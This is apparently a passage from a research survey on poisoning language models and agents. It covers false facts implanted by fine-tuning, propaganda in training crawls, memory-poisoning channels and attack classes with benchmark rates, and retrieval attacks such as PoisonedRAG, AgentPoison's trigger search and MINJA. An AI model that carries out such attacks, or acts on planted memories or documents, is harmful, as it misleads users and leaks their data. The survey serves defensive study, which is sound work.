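A model might repeat a false claim when asked about it but ignore it everywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how closely an implanted fact resembles one learned in ordinary pretraining. They wanted to know whether developers could control a model's factual beliefs for safety purposes, but their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, is close to what a poisoner would do.

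For each false fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then generated 40,000 varied documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

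One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. None of these requests mentioned the false temperature, but the right answer to each would change if it were true. Except for the most absurd facts, the models usually gave answers consistent with the false claim. A poisoned fact can therefore affect answers to questions only indirectly related to what the attacker wrote. Fine-tuning on varied documents spread the false facts much better than fine-tuning on paraphrases of the same description.

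The implanted facts also persisted when the model was challenged. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and that it should answer from first principles, only slightly reduced its agreement with them. Four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions had a similarly small effect. Giving a reasoning model (Qwen3-32B) more time to think made no consistent difference. These results cast doubt on any defence that asks a model to check its own answer without outside evidence.

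The main limit on implanting a false fact was its plausibility. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes found most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended. Nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted those events, and an attacker has the same advantage on any subject that little has been written about.

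Weight editing did poorly in the same tests, which seems to conflict with the results of Han and colleagues. The results may differ because the two groups inserted different kinds of facts. Han and colleagues changed single associations, such as a drug and the condition it treats. Slocum and colleagues had to break a long description into many one-sentence edits, and the edited models often learned one consequence of the fact but not the others. Slocum and colleagues also used a different editing method and a much larger model. An edit may change what a model says about insulin without changing the treatment plan it would write.

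When a false fact appeared only in the prompt, it affected the model's answers, but the model abandoned it when challenged. This difference from learned facts may partly depend on training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about many facts, each document preceded by a statement of its fact. The models then treated new facts in their prompts more like learned ones. On some tests they came close to models fine-tuned on each fact separately, but on others they fell short.

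These experiments show how firmly a model can hold a falsehood after concentrated training. Slocum and colleagues used more than 20 times as many documents for one fact as Alber and colleagues used in their smallest effective dose, which was about 1,700 articles. Slocum and colleagues' documents also made up half the training text, compared with 0.001% for Alber and colleagues' articles. It is unknown whether a model would hold a falsehood as firmly if it were spread thinly through the training text.

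### Text published for training crawlers

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that they were apparently meant more for AI training data than for human readers. The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" are more cautious, calling it the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Evidence of intent is stronger for the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. According to Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Bloomberg reported on the agency's leaked plans for reference websites built specifically for AI developers to scrape, though the plans are not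 evidence that any model learned from the sites.

Some of this text has reached the web archives that developers use for training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in the same crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. That is close to the share at which Alber and colleagues found harm, but the Pravda articles cover many subjects, and developers' filters would discard some of them. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a training pipeline that excludes the network's domains.

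Researchers can test whether a model has trained on a text by giving it the opening and checking whether it reproduces the rest. DFRLab did this with Llama 3.1 405B, but that model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not settle whether models have learned from Pravda. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT with a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising their wording.

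The best evidence that propaganda in training data changes a model's answers comes from Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. When the researchers continued Llama 2 13B's pretraining on as few as 6,400 such documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect, so the language alone does not explain the change. The researchers also found that commercial models could complete 3 to 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that they had also trained on it.

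Most of this text was not strictly poison, because state media write mainly for human readers. The experiment also measured how favourable an answer was, which is harder to check than a false fact. But it shows that a government can influence a model by supplying much of the available text on a subject. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state-controlled outlets produced 39% of the state media pages in their English web data in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Editorially independent public broadcasters produced the rest. The recent increase came mainly from publishers blocking web crawlers, which removed far more independent pages than state-controlled ones. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur data.

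### Learned in training or found by search

Most reports of chatbots repeating Russian propaganda concern products that search the web before they answer. A link to a Pravda page shows that the system retrieved the page, but not whether the model learned the page's claims in training. Press coverage has blurred this difference. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its title but quotes NewsGuard, the company behind the finding, describing an infiltration of "retrieved data".

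NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for including in the 33% some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported the false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites. Nearly all the citations were in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material.

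GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found a higher rate when it deliberately tested subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. The choice of subjects probably accounts for much of the gap between 5% and 70%, so neither figure shows how often models repeat such claims in general.

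Timing can also help to show whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or found it by searching. In early 2024, Swedish researchers published two blog posts and two obviously fake papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot and Gemini were describing it as real. That is very little time to collect new data, train a model and release it, so the chatbots had probably found the texts by searching.

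None of this rules out some influence from training. Counting citations cannot detect a claim that a model learned in training, because the claim comes without a link. Data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages, make a model more likely to pick up a falsehood through either web search or training, because there is little accurate text to compete with it. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to separate the two routes, since a model that still repeats the claim must have learned it in training or made it up.

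## How false entries are written into an agent's memory

One web page, email or file can be enough to poison an agent's memory, so an attacker does not need hundreds of documents. Dash and colleagues define a memory store *S*, a write function *W* and a retrieval function *R*. The attacker controls part of the context that *W* takes as input. A write succeeds if the updated store contains the attacker's intended entry or a paraphrase of it. The entry does harm only if *R* returns it in a later session and it affects the agent's answer or action.

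The effect of a false entry depends on the type of memory it is in. A false entry in factual memory, such as a wrong address for the company's help desk, misinforms the agent. A false record in experience memory describes a success that never happened, which the agent may imitate. A false step in procedural memory directly determines what the agent does, so Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target.

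The assumed attacker can only place text where the agent will read it. They cannot see the memory, change the system prompt or send messages as the user, and do not know which model the agent runs on.

### Four write channels

An entry can enter an agent's memory through four channels, which differ in what starts the write and who decides its content. In one, an explicit instruction to remember something starts the write, and the agent stores what the instruction states without judging whether it is worth keeping. Users often give such instructions, but attackers can use this channel too, because the model may mistake a sentence in a document for a request from the user. Dash and colleagues call writes through this channel direct and writes through the other three inferred, because in those the model works out what to store.

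Many agents also have a standing policy in their system prompt of saving useful information. Anything the agent reads can then trigger a write, and the model decides what to save by judging whether the content fits the policy. These policies are often vague. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and in the version that Dash and colleagues examined, its policy set little more than relevance or importance as the criterion for saving. Hermes, the other agent they tested, saves the user's preferences, facts about its environment, project conventions and completed work without being asked, according to *Persistent Memory*, the documentation from its developer, Nous Research. A background review of the conversation can add more entries, and by default nobody has to approve any of the entries Hermes saves.

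Summarisation, also called compaction, starts when the context window fills up or a session ends. Following a standard prompt, the model condenses the conversation and keeps the parts it rates as important. These prompts rarely include an instruction to separate the user's statements from web page text. An attacker can also influence when summarisation happens, because everything the agent reads takes up space in the context. A document of the right length can trigger the summary while the malicious passage is still in the context.

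Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill. An agent may do this after finding a new workflow, recovering from an error, accepting a correction from the user or simply succeeding, and it judges for itself whether the steps are worth keeping. If the user asks for the skill, Dash and colleagues count the write as an explicit instruction instead. Hermes had this channel when Dash and colleagues ran their tests, and OpenClaw did not. In June 2026, OpenClaw announced one with a review step, explaining that a mistake in a skill can affect all later work of the same kind. By November, according to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, new skills took effect immediately by default, although users could undo each change or switch the review back on.

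### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues divide attacks on these channels into six classes. One is explicit command insertion, in which a page, document or tool output contains an instruction to remember something. The attack works when the model mistakes the instruction for the user's own, because agents typically have no check between deciding to save an entry and storing it.

In conditional command insertion, an attacker plants text in a document, instructing the agent to save something to memory once the real user gives a common affirmative reply. The agent summarises the document and asks the user a question. If the user says "yes", the agent saves the entry, although the user was only answering the question they saw.

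In salience-driven compaction poisoning, an attacker repeats a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, throughout the material the agent reads. When the model summarises the session, it treats repetition as a sign of importance, so the claim is likely to be written to memory.

Policy-conformant fact injection presents a falsehood as ordinary knowledge about the world or the user. The agent saves it because it looks like the useful information covered by the standing policy. False precedent insertion exploits the same policy with a made-up record of a successful task. The record is laid out like the agent's own and includes the attacker's step among the ordinary ones.

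In skill-procedure insertion, an attacker gets the agent to perform a task that includes the attacker's step, then save the whole sequence as a skill. This is possible because Hermes saved new skills without inspecting them when Dash and colleagues tested it. When Hermes later revises a skill, it treats any step that ran without an error as validated, including the attacker's.

Fact injection, false precedents and skill insertion are weak-signal attacks, meaning their text contains no telltale wording. Commands tend to mention remembering, saving or future sessions, so a filter can look for such phrases, but a false statement can have exactly the same form as a true one. Suppose staff read in a network guide that they must re-enter their passwords at a certain web address to stay connected. The sentence is harmful only if an attacker owns the address, and its wording doesn't show who the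 owner is. To recognise the attack, the agent needs outside information, such as the company's own list of its addresses. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors, and the best caught 84% of strong-signal attacks but only 43% of weak-signal ones.

The categories of strong and weak signals overlap somewhat. Dash and colleagues class compaction poisoning as a strong signal, but their test cases range from imperative sentences to repeated statements in the document's normal style. A filter for commands would find little in the repeated statements.

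An entry can also be harmless by itself when the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who splits a falsehood across several messages. The attacker mentions two deployment environments in one message, says the new one is faster in another, and gives its address in a third. An agent that retrieves all three may send its work to the attacker's server. Other entries stay dormant until a particular kind of task comes up, a delay that *Hidden in Memory* (2026) also studies. Gao and colleagues tested ten models on 1,227 cases of direct, split and dormant poisoning. Without a defence, the models gave the response the attacker wanted in 55% to 67% of cases. Checking each entry as the agent saved it worked fairly well against openly harmful entries but much less well against split and dormant ones.

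### How often the attacks succeeded on MPBench

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure these attacks. It contains 3,240 attack cases, 600 for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. In each case, the agent receives an ordinary task, such as dealing with an email or running a script, and the material for that task contains the poison. After the session, a separate language model checks the agent's memory for the attacker's entry. If the entry is there, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the separate model checks whether the agent's response reflects it.

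The benchmark therefore measures a write rate, the share of all cases in which the entry reached memory, and an influence rate, the share of those writes that affected the later session. Dash and colleagues ran both agents with their default settings on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Attack class | OpenClaw, write rate | OpenClaw, influence rate | Hermes, write rate | Hermes, influence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
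| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Fact injection | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average of the classes | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

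Multiplying the two rates for a class gives the chance that a single attempt affects a later session. This chance averages about 5% across the classes on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Only Hermes faced the skill attacks, but they do not explain the difference, because leaving them out would slightly raise both of Hermes's averages.

The two agents ran on the same model, so the gap in write rates comes from how their developers built them. Dash and colleagues attribute it mainly to Hermes's more permissive policy on what to save. This fits the results for fact injection, which depends on that policy and shows the largest gap, 64.50% against 8.33%. They also argue that an attacker can easily reach the 2,200-character threshold at which Hermes compacts its memory.

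The difference in influence rates has to do with how each agent retrieves its memory. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the context, alongside the instructions the model gives the highest priority. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, consults its memory only when it calls a search tool. A poisoned entry has no effect if the agent does not search or the search misses it.

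The developers' documentation supports much of this explanation but differs on two details. Nous Research says that one memory file can hold at most 2,200 characters and that Hermes does not compact it automatically. A write that would exceed the limit fails, and the agent has to shorten or remove entries before trying again. Hermes may have changed since the experiment, but if it already worked this way, the limit explains less about its high write rate for compaction poisoning.

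OpenClaw's *Memory overview* from May 2026 describes a long-term memory file that loads at the start of every direct-message session, together with the notes for that day and the day before. An entry in any of these files would reach the model without a search. The influence rate on OpenClaw may therefore depend partly on which file the agent wrote the entry to. Both products now have safeguards, so the MPBench rates may not hold for the current versions. Hermes scans new entries for signs of injection, and OpenClaw leaves memory files out of the automatic context if it has recorded them as untrusted.

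Plain commands had the lowest write rate of all six classes on Hermes, and on OpenClaw they did worse than a made-up record of past work. Conditional commands succeeded far more often than plain ones on both agents, perhaps because the write follows a message from the real user. Once in memory, though, commands had more effect on Hermes than false facts or precedents did. These results suggest that entries that look like facts, though harder to detect, are less certain to change what the agent does.

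### Different conditions, different rates

The low write rate for plain commands may be partly due to how MPBench presents the poison. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, Dash and colleagues put the poisoned material next to the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data. An agent in ordinary use would fetch the material with a tool and might receive no such warning.

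*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) reports much higher rates for a similar attack. The user gives the agent a document and asks a question about it that is unrelated to the attack. The document also contains an instruction to store a rule that will leak private information during later tasks, for instance by adding the attacker to a calendar event. Huang and colleagues tried 360 such documents on OpenClaw and Claude Code with three models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The agent saved the rule to memory in 73.7% of trials on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. On OpenClaw, the rate was 99.4% for plain text, 67.2% for PDFs and 54.5% for images. Plain text goes straight into the agent's context, while the agent usually needs a tool to read a PDF or image. Huang and colleagues suggest that the system is more likely to mark content as untrusted when it comes through a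 tool.

The stored rule caused a leak in 55.5% of later sessions on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. The increase was most striking for Claude Code running on Qwen3-Max, which leaked information in only 6.4% of the sessions in which it read the document but in 70.0% of the later ones. Part of the increase may reflect the tasks, because those in the later sessions were the kind to which the rule applied. But it also fits the idea that an agent is more likely to follow text once it has saved it.

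Some memory systems save information without the agent deciding to. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source systems, passing the record of each session to memory when the session ended. The researchers added one poisoned instruction to a tool's output in the first session of each of 93 task sequences. At least a fragment of the instruction reached memory in 98% to 99% of runs in four of the systems, and in 61% of runs in the fifth, Mem0. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from the session, which may remove some instructions. This offers only limited protection, because the rate rose to 77% when the researchers optimised the instruction's wording for Mem0.

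These write rates are weak evidence of the eventual harm, because a high rate may only mean that a system stores nearly everything. The agents carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system.

Poison can also spread within a memory after the first false entry is written. If an agent retrieves a poisoned entry and acts on it, saving a record of that session may create another poisoned entry or alter a harmless one. Yang and colleagues found that, among later sessions in which a system retrieved any poison, 18% to 40% involved at least one of these secondary entries, depending on the system. Deleting the original entry would therefore not always remove the attacker's influence.

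### Companies that try to plant recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to write entries into the memories of other people's assistants. Many assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a prompt already filled in. The prompts behind these buttons contained a request to summarise the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future answers.

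Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial services, where a biased recommendation could do serious damage. The most aggressive prompts were written to store entire passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package advertised as a way to get websites cited by AI assistants, so a company can now adopt the technique by installing a plugin.

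These buttons use the explicit-instruction channel. The user's click places the instruction in the user's own message, where an assistant has less reason to distrust it than in a document. In MPBench, Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can send messages as the user, so the MPBench rates do not measure how well the buttons work.

Microsoft's counts do not show this either, because they cover only attempts. They record how many different prompts and companies the researchers saw, but not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant, no longer occurred. The number of attempts may be much larger than Microsoft counted, because people also encounter links outside emails.

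In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) reports a head of threat intelligence's view that memory poisoning is still mainly something researchers demonstrate and that attackers do not yet use it widely.

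## How poisoned documents and memories are retrieved and acted on

An entry planted by an attacker affects the model's answer only if someone asks a question that retrieves it and the model relies on it. The model may not use the entry if other entries contradict it or if it has little to do with the task.

### How similarity search ranks entries

A common way to compare embeddings is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two embeddings by the product of their lengths:

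sim(*q*, *d*) = *q*·*d* / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The score approaches 1 as the directions of the two embeddings get closer. The system scores each entry *d* against the question *q* and gives the model the *k* highest-scoring entries.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how long they have to return a laptop, and the question's embedding is (2, 2, 1). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The assistant's document store contains the shop's returns policy, a laptop buying guide, and a planted passage that repeats the question and gives a false deadline.

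| Entry | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage | (6, 7, 6) | 32 / (3 × 11) = 0.97 |
| Returns policy | (6, 2, 3) | 19 / (3 × 7) = 0.90 |
| Laptop buying guide | (0, 4, 3) | 11 / (3 × 5) = 0.73 |

The policy has the right answer, but it also covers shoes, gift cards and postage, which pull its embedding away from this question. The planted passage covers only this question, so its embedding stays closer. An attacker can tailor a passage this narrowly because, unlike honest authors, they don't need to serve many readers, and the retrieval score does not measure whether the passage is true.

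If *k* is 1, the model receives only the false deadline. If *k* is 2, it also receives the policy and has to choose between them, unless the attacker has planted a second passage that takes the policy's place. A system with no minimum score returns *k* entries however poorly they match, so a planted entry can be retrieved for questions it has little to do with.

### Injection, retrieval and use

An attack through a document store or a memory succeeds if the entry gets into the store (*I*), the system retrieves it for a later question (*R*), and the model uses it as the attacker intended (*U*). The chance of all three is

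P(success) = P(*I*) × P(*R* | *I*) × P(*U* | *I*, *R*)

where the vertical bar means "given". If 90% of attempts store the entry, the system retrieves 60% of the stored entries, and the model acts on half of those, the attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27% of attempts. The later rates leave out every attempt that has already failed, so researchers can correctly report a 90% rate for an attack that works about a quarter of the time.

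The MemoryDojo benchmark shows how much retrieval can matter. Two of the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, A-MEM and Graphiti, stored at least part of the poison in nearly every run, but A-MEM retrieved poison in 90% of later sessions and Graphiti in only 33%. Graphiti keeps whole sessions but returns short facts drawn from them, which may omit the poison. With both systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in about 23% of the sessions in which it received poison. Multiplying the two rates gives an attack success rate of about 21% across all later sessions for A-MEM and 8% for Graphiti.

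### PoisonedRAG: planting documents

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who can add passages to a document store but cannot read the store or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker cannot examine the retriever either. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and has a language model write a passage of about 30 words that supports the answer. If the passage alone does not lead a model to give that answer, the attacker generates another. Finally, the attacker puts the question in front of the passage, which brings the passage's embedding close to the question's.

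The researchers attacked 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, whose stores held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. They planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages to answer each one. An attack succeeded if the false answer appeared in the model's reply. In the harder version of the attack, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the success rates were 97%, 99% and 91%.

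Both parts of the planted passage mattered. When the researchers planted only the question, the system retrieved it every time, but the model gave the false answer to 3% of the questions in the smallest store. When they planted only the supporting text, about half of the retrieved passages were poisoned and the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

The success rate also fell when the system retrieved more than five passages, because the additional ones were unpoisoned. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the system retrieves more poisoned passages than passages containing the correct answer. Poisoned passages may meet this condition without being a majority of those retrieved, because many unpoisoned passages about a subject probably do not state the answer. With the largest store, planting only the supporting text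 put an average of 1.8 poisoned passages among the five retrieved, yet the attack succeeded on 57% of questions.

The attacker has to predict what people will ask, but not their exact words. When Zou and colleagues had a language model rephrase the questions, the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. It succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that ran its own searches over several steps. All of these questions had short factual answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on requests for advice or analysis.

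### AgentPoison: a trigger for retrieval

Some agents store past requests with their solutions. When a new request arrives, they look up the most similar past requests and imitate the solutions. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, planted a backdoor in such a memory without changing the model's weights. Their attacker can add a few entries to the memory and knows which embedding model the agent uses. The attack also requires the victim's request to contain the attacker's trigger.

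The attacker searches for a short phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The search minimises

*L*_uni + *λL*_cpt

where *L*_uni falls as triggered requests move away from clusters of ordinary ones, *L*_cpt is the average distance of triggered requests from their own centre, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The phrase must also read naturally and lead the model to the intended action. Since the planted entries contain the same phrase, they are the nearest neighbours of any triggered request, while ordinary requests stay far away from them.

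The researchers planted 20 entries among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and 2 among a health-records agent's 700 experiences. On average, all the retrieved entries were poisoned in 81.2% of triggered requests. When that happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The harmful outcome, such as a collision, followed 62.6% of triggered requests. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1% on average.

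The retrieval and action rates multiply to about 48%, so the 62.6% rate of harmful outcomes must include some that came about in other ways. In one version of the health-records agent, built on Llama 3, the agent chose the attacker's action in 21.5% of cases, but 65.6% of cases ended in the harmful outcome. Without an attack, that agent handled only 37.7% of requests correctly, so some of the apparent harm may have been ordinary error. The abstract claims an attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of harm.

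### MINJA: poisoning through ordinary queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out just by sending queries to an agent whose memory is shared with other users. The attacker doesn't need to write to the agent's memory directly or get a trigger into someone else's request, and few attackers can do both.

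In a hospital, for example, the attacker might want questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker sends a normal-looking query with added text that leads the agent to reason that the first patient's records are now under the second patient's number. The agent saves this reasoning as an example of a completed task. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the added text, which makes the stored examples look more like ordinary ones. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve one of these examples and look up the wrong patient.

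In MINJA's original tests, agents stored the malicious records over 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether the attack would work as well on an agent already in use. They attacked a health-records agent with 50 variants of the added text, aimed at one pair of patients and one question. In the basic version, the memory was empty, the attacker sent two queries, and the agent retrieved up to three records. The researchers then tested the attack on an agent that already held six honest records, two of them about the victim.

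| Honest records at the start | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

This agent compares texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The doctor's question does not contain the second patient's number, so legitimate records about the victim are often closer to the question than the poisoned records are. With GPT-4o-mini, six legitimate records reduced the rate of poisoned records entering the context from 100% to 27%. Doubling the number of attack queries to four made no significant difference.

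With Llama, the reported injection rate stayed near 100%, but the attack never succeeded. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest that the model followed the correct examples. The last row of the table supports the idea that legitimate records also affect the model's output. The attacker sent four queries in that test, so the memory held about ten records and the agent retrieved nearly all of them. The attack still succeeded less often than when the memory was empty.

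The researchers expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to attack. That probably depends on which records the system holds, because a million records about other patients may do little to protect a newly admitted patient. The experiment is too small to give a general success rate.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with a different attack and five other memory systems. When they filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the tasks began, every system retrieved less poison, and the agents carried out the attacker's aim in no more than 5.3% of later sessions. With Letta, retrieval of poison fell from 56% to 8% of sessions, and the attack never succeeded. With Memora, the agent still carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of runs, so a low rate per session can add up to a considerable risk for an agent in constant use.

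### False memories in later sessions

*Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026 by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, measures all three stages on newer models. The attacker controls only a document the user gives the assistant and wants the assistant to save a false memory about the user.

The researchers paired documents with false memories to make 700 test cases. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and code. In 500 cases, the memory concerned the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as recommending a brand the user supposedly prefers. In the other 200, the memory was meant to change an agent's actions, for example by making the agent send files to an outside address. All 700 cases used the same attack template. The researchers counted an injection as successful only if the saved memory kept the attacker's intended meaning.

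When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the behaviour memories and 91.5% of the action memories, while Kimi K2.6 saved 95% and 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest, at 64.2% and 6.5%. Most models wrote fewer false memories when a separate program decided what to save. GPT-5.5's rate for action memories fell to 46.5%, probably because the attack then had to get past two models.

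Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the successful attacks on the companies' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. This shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often, because the researchers chose cases that had already succeeded.

The tests of the later stages used 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the original document. Half of the new tasks were related to the false memory. The behaviour tests were conversations of three to six turns, and the action tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw.

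When a separate language model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the false one for 90% to 98% of related tasks but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once an action memory was in the context, the models did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of related tasks, which is the paper's headline range, but in only 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. For behaviour memories, the range on related tasks was 42% to 85%.

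Similarity search was much less selective. The researchers put each false memory in a pool of 40 to 60 and retrieved the 5 most similar to the task. For unrelated tasks, this returned 3% to 6% of the behaviour memories but 98% to 99% of the action memories. The search had no minimum score, so it always returned 5 memories, and the action memories ranked highly even when the subject was different because they were worded much like requests to an agent.

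The models also seemed less cautious about using memories than about saving them. Memories designed to leak data were among the hardest to get saved, but once in the context, they led to the attacker's action in 44% to 67% of tasks, more often than any other type of action memory. This is another sign that agents trust text more once it has been saved.

### Why the end-to-end rates are lower

Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated how often the whole attack succeeded for five of the models. When a language model chose the memories, the attack succeeded on 41.0% to 73.9% of related tasks for behaviour memories and 3.0% to 66.0% for action memories. It succeeded on at most 1% of unrelated tasks for behaviour memories and 5% for action memories. The table shows the stages for action memories.

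| Model | Injection | Retrieval, related tasks | Use, related tasks | End to end, related tasks | End to end, unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% | 3.0% |

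(The injection column covers the memories tested on related tasks.)

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three stage rates (0.790 × 0.987 × 0.833) gives an end-to-end rate of 65.0%. This is lower than any of the stage rates because it counts every failed attempt, including those in which the model never saved the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest example of this effect. In the separate test of use, the researchers supplied the false memories so that every model faced the same number of tasks, and Claude acted on 60% of them when the task was related. In the full attack, Claude saved only 3 of 100 false memories. All three were retrieved and used, so the attack succeeded 3 times.

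The rates for different stages can be multiplied only if they describe the same cases. The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 is for behaviour memories and the 60% to 89% range is for action memories, so their product would not describe any attack in the study.

Pulipaka and colleagues did not measure how often models used memories found by similarity search, so they used the rate for memories chosen by a language model instead. For Gemini on unrelated tasks, that rate was 41.7%, based on only 12 memories that the language model had judged relevant. This gives an estimated end-to-end attack success rate of 27.5%. When every saved memory was in the context, Gemini used 10.6% of them on unrelated tasks, and the attack succeeded 7% of the time. The true success rate with similarity search is therefore probably much closer to 7% than to 27.5%.

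## Screening, provenance rules and repair

Most defences against poisoning assess text by its wording, source or resemblance to other entries, without testing whether its claims are true. They therefore need no outside evidence and can run on everything an agent reads or stores, but a false statement can get through if it is worded normally and comes from an accepted source.

### Training data and finished models

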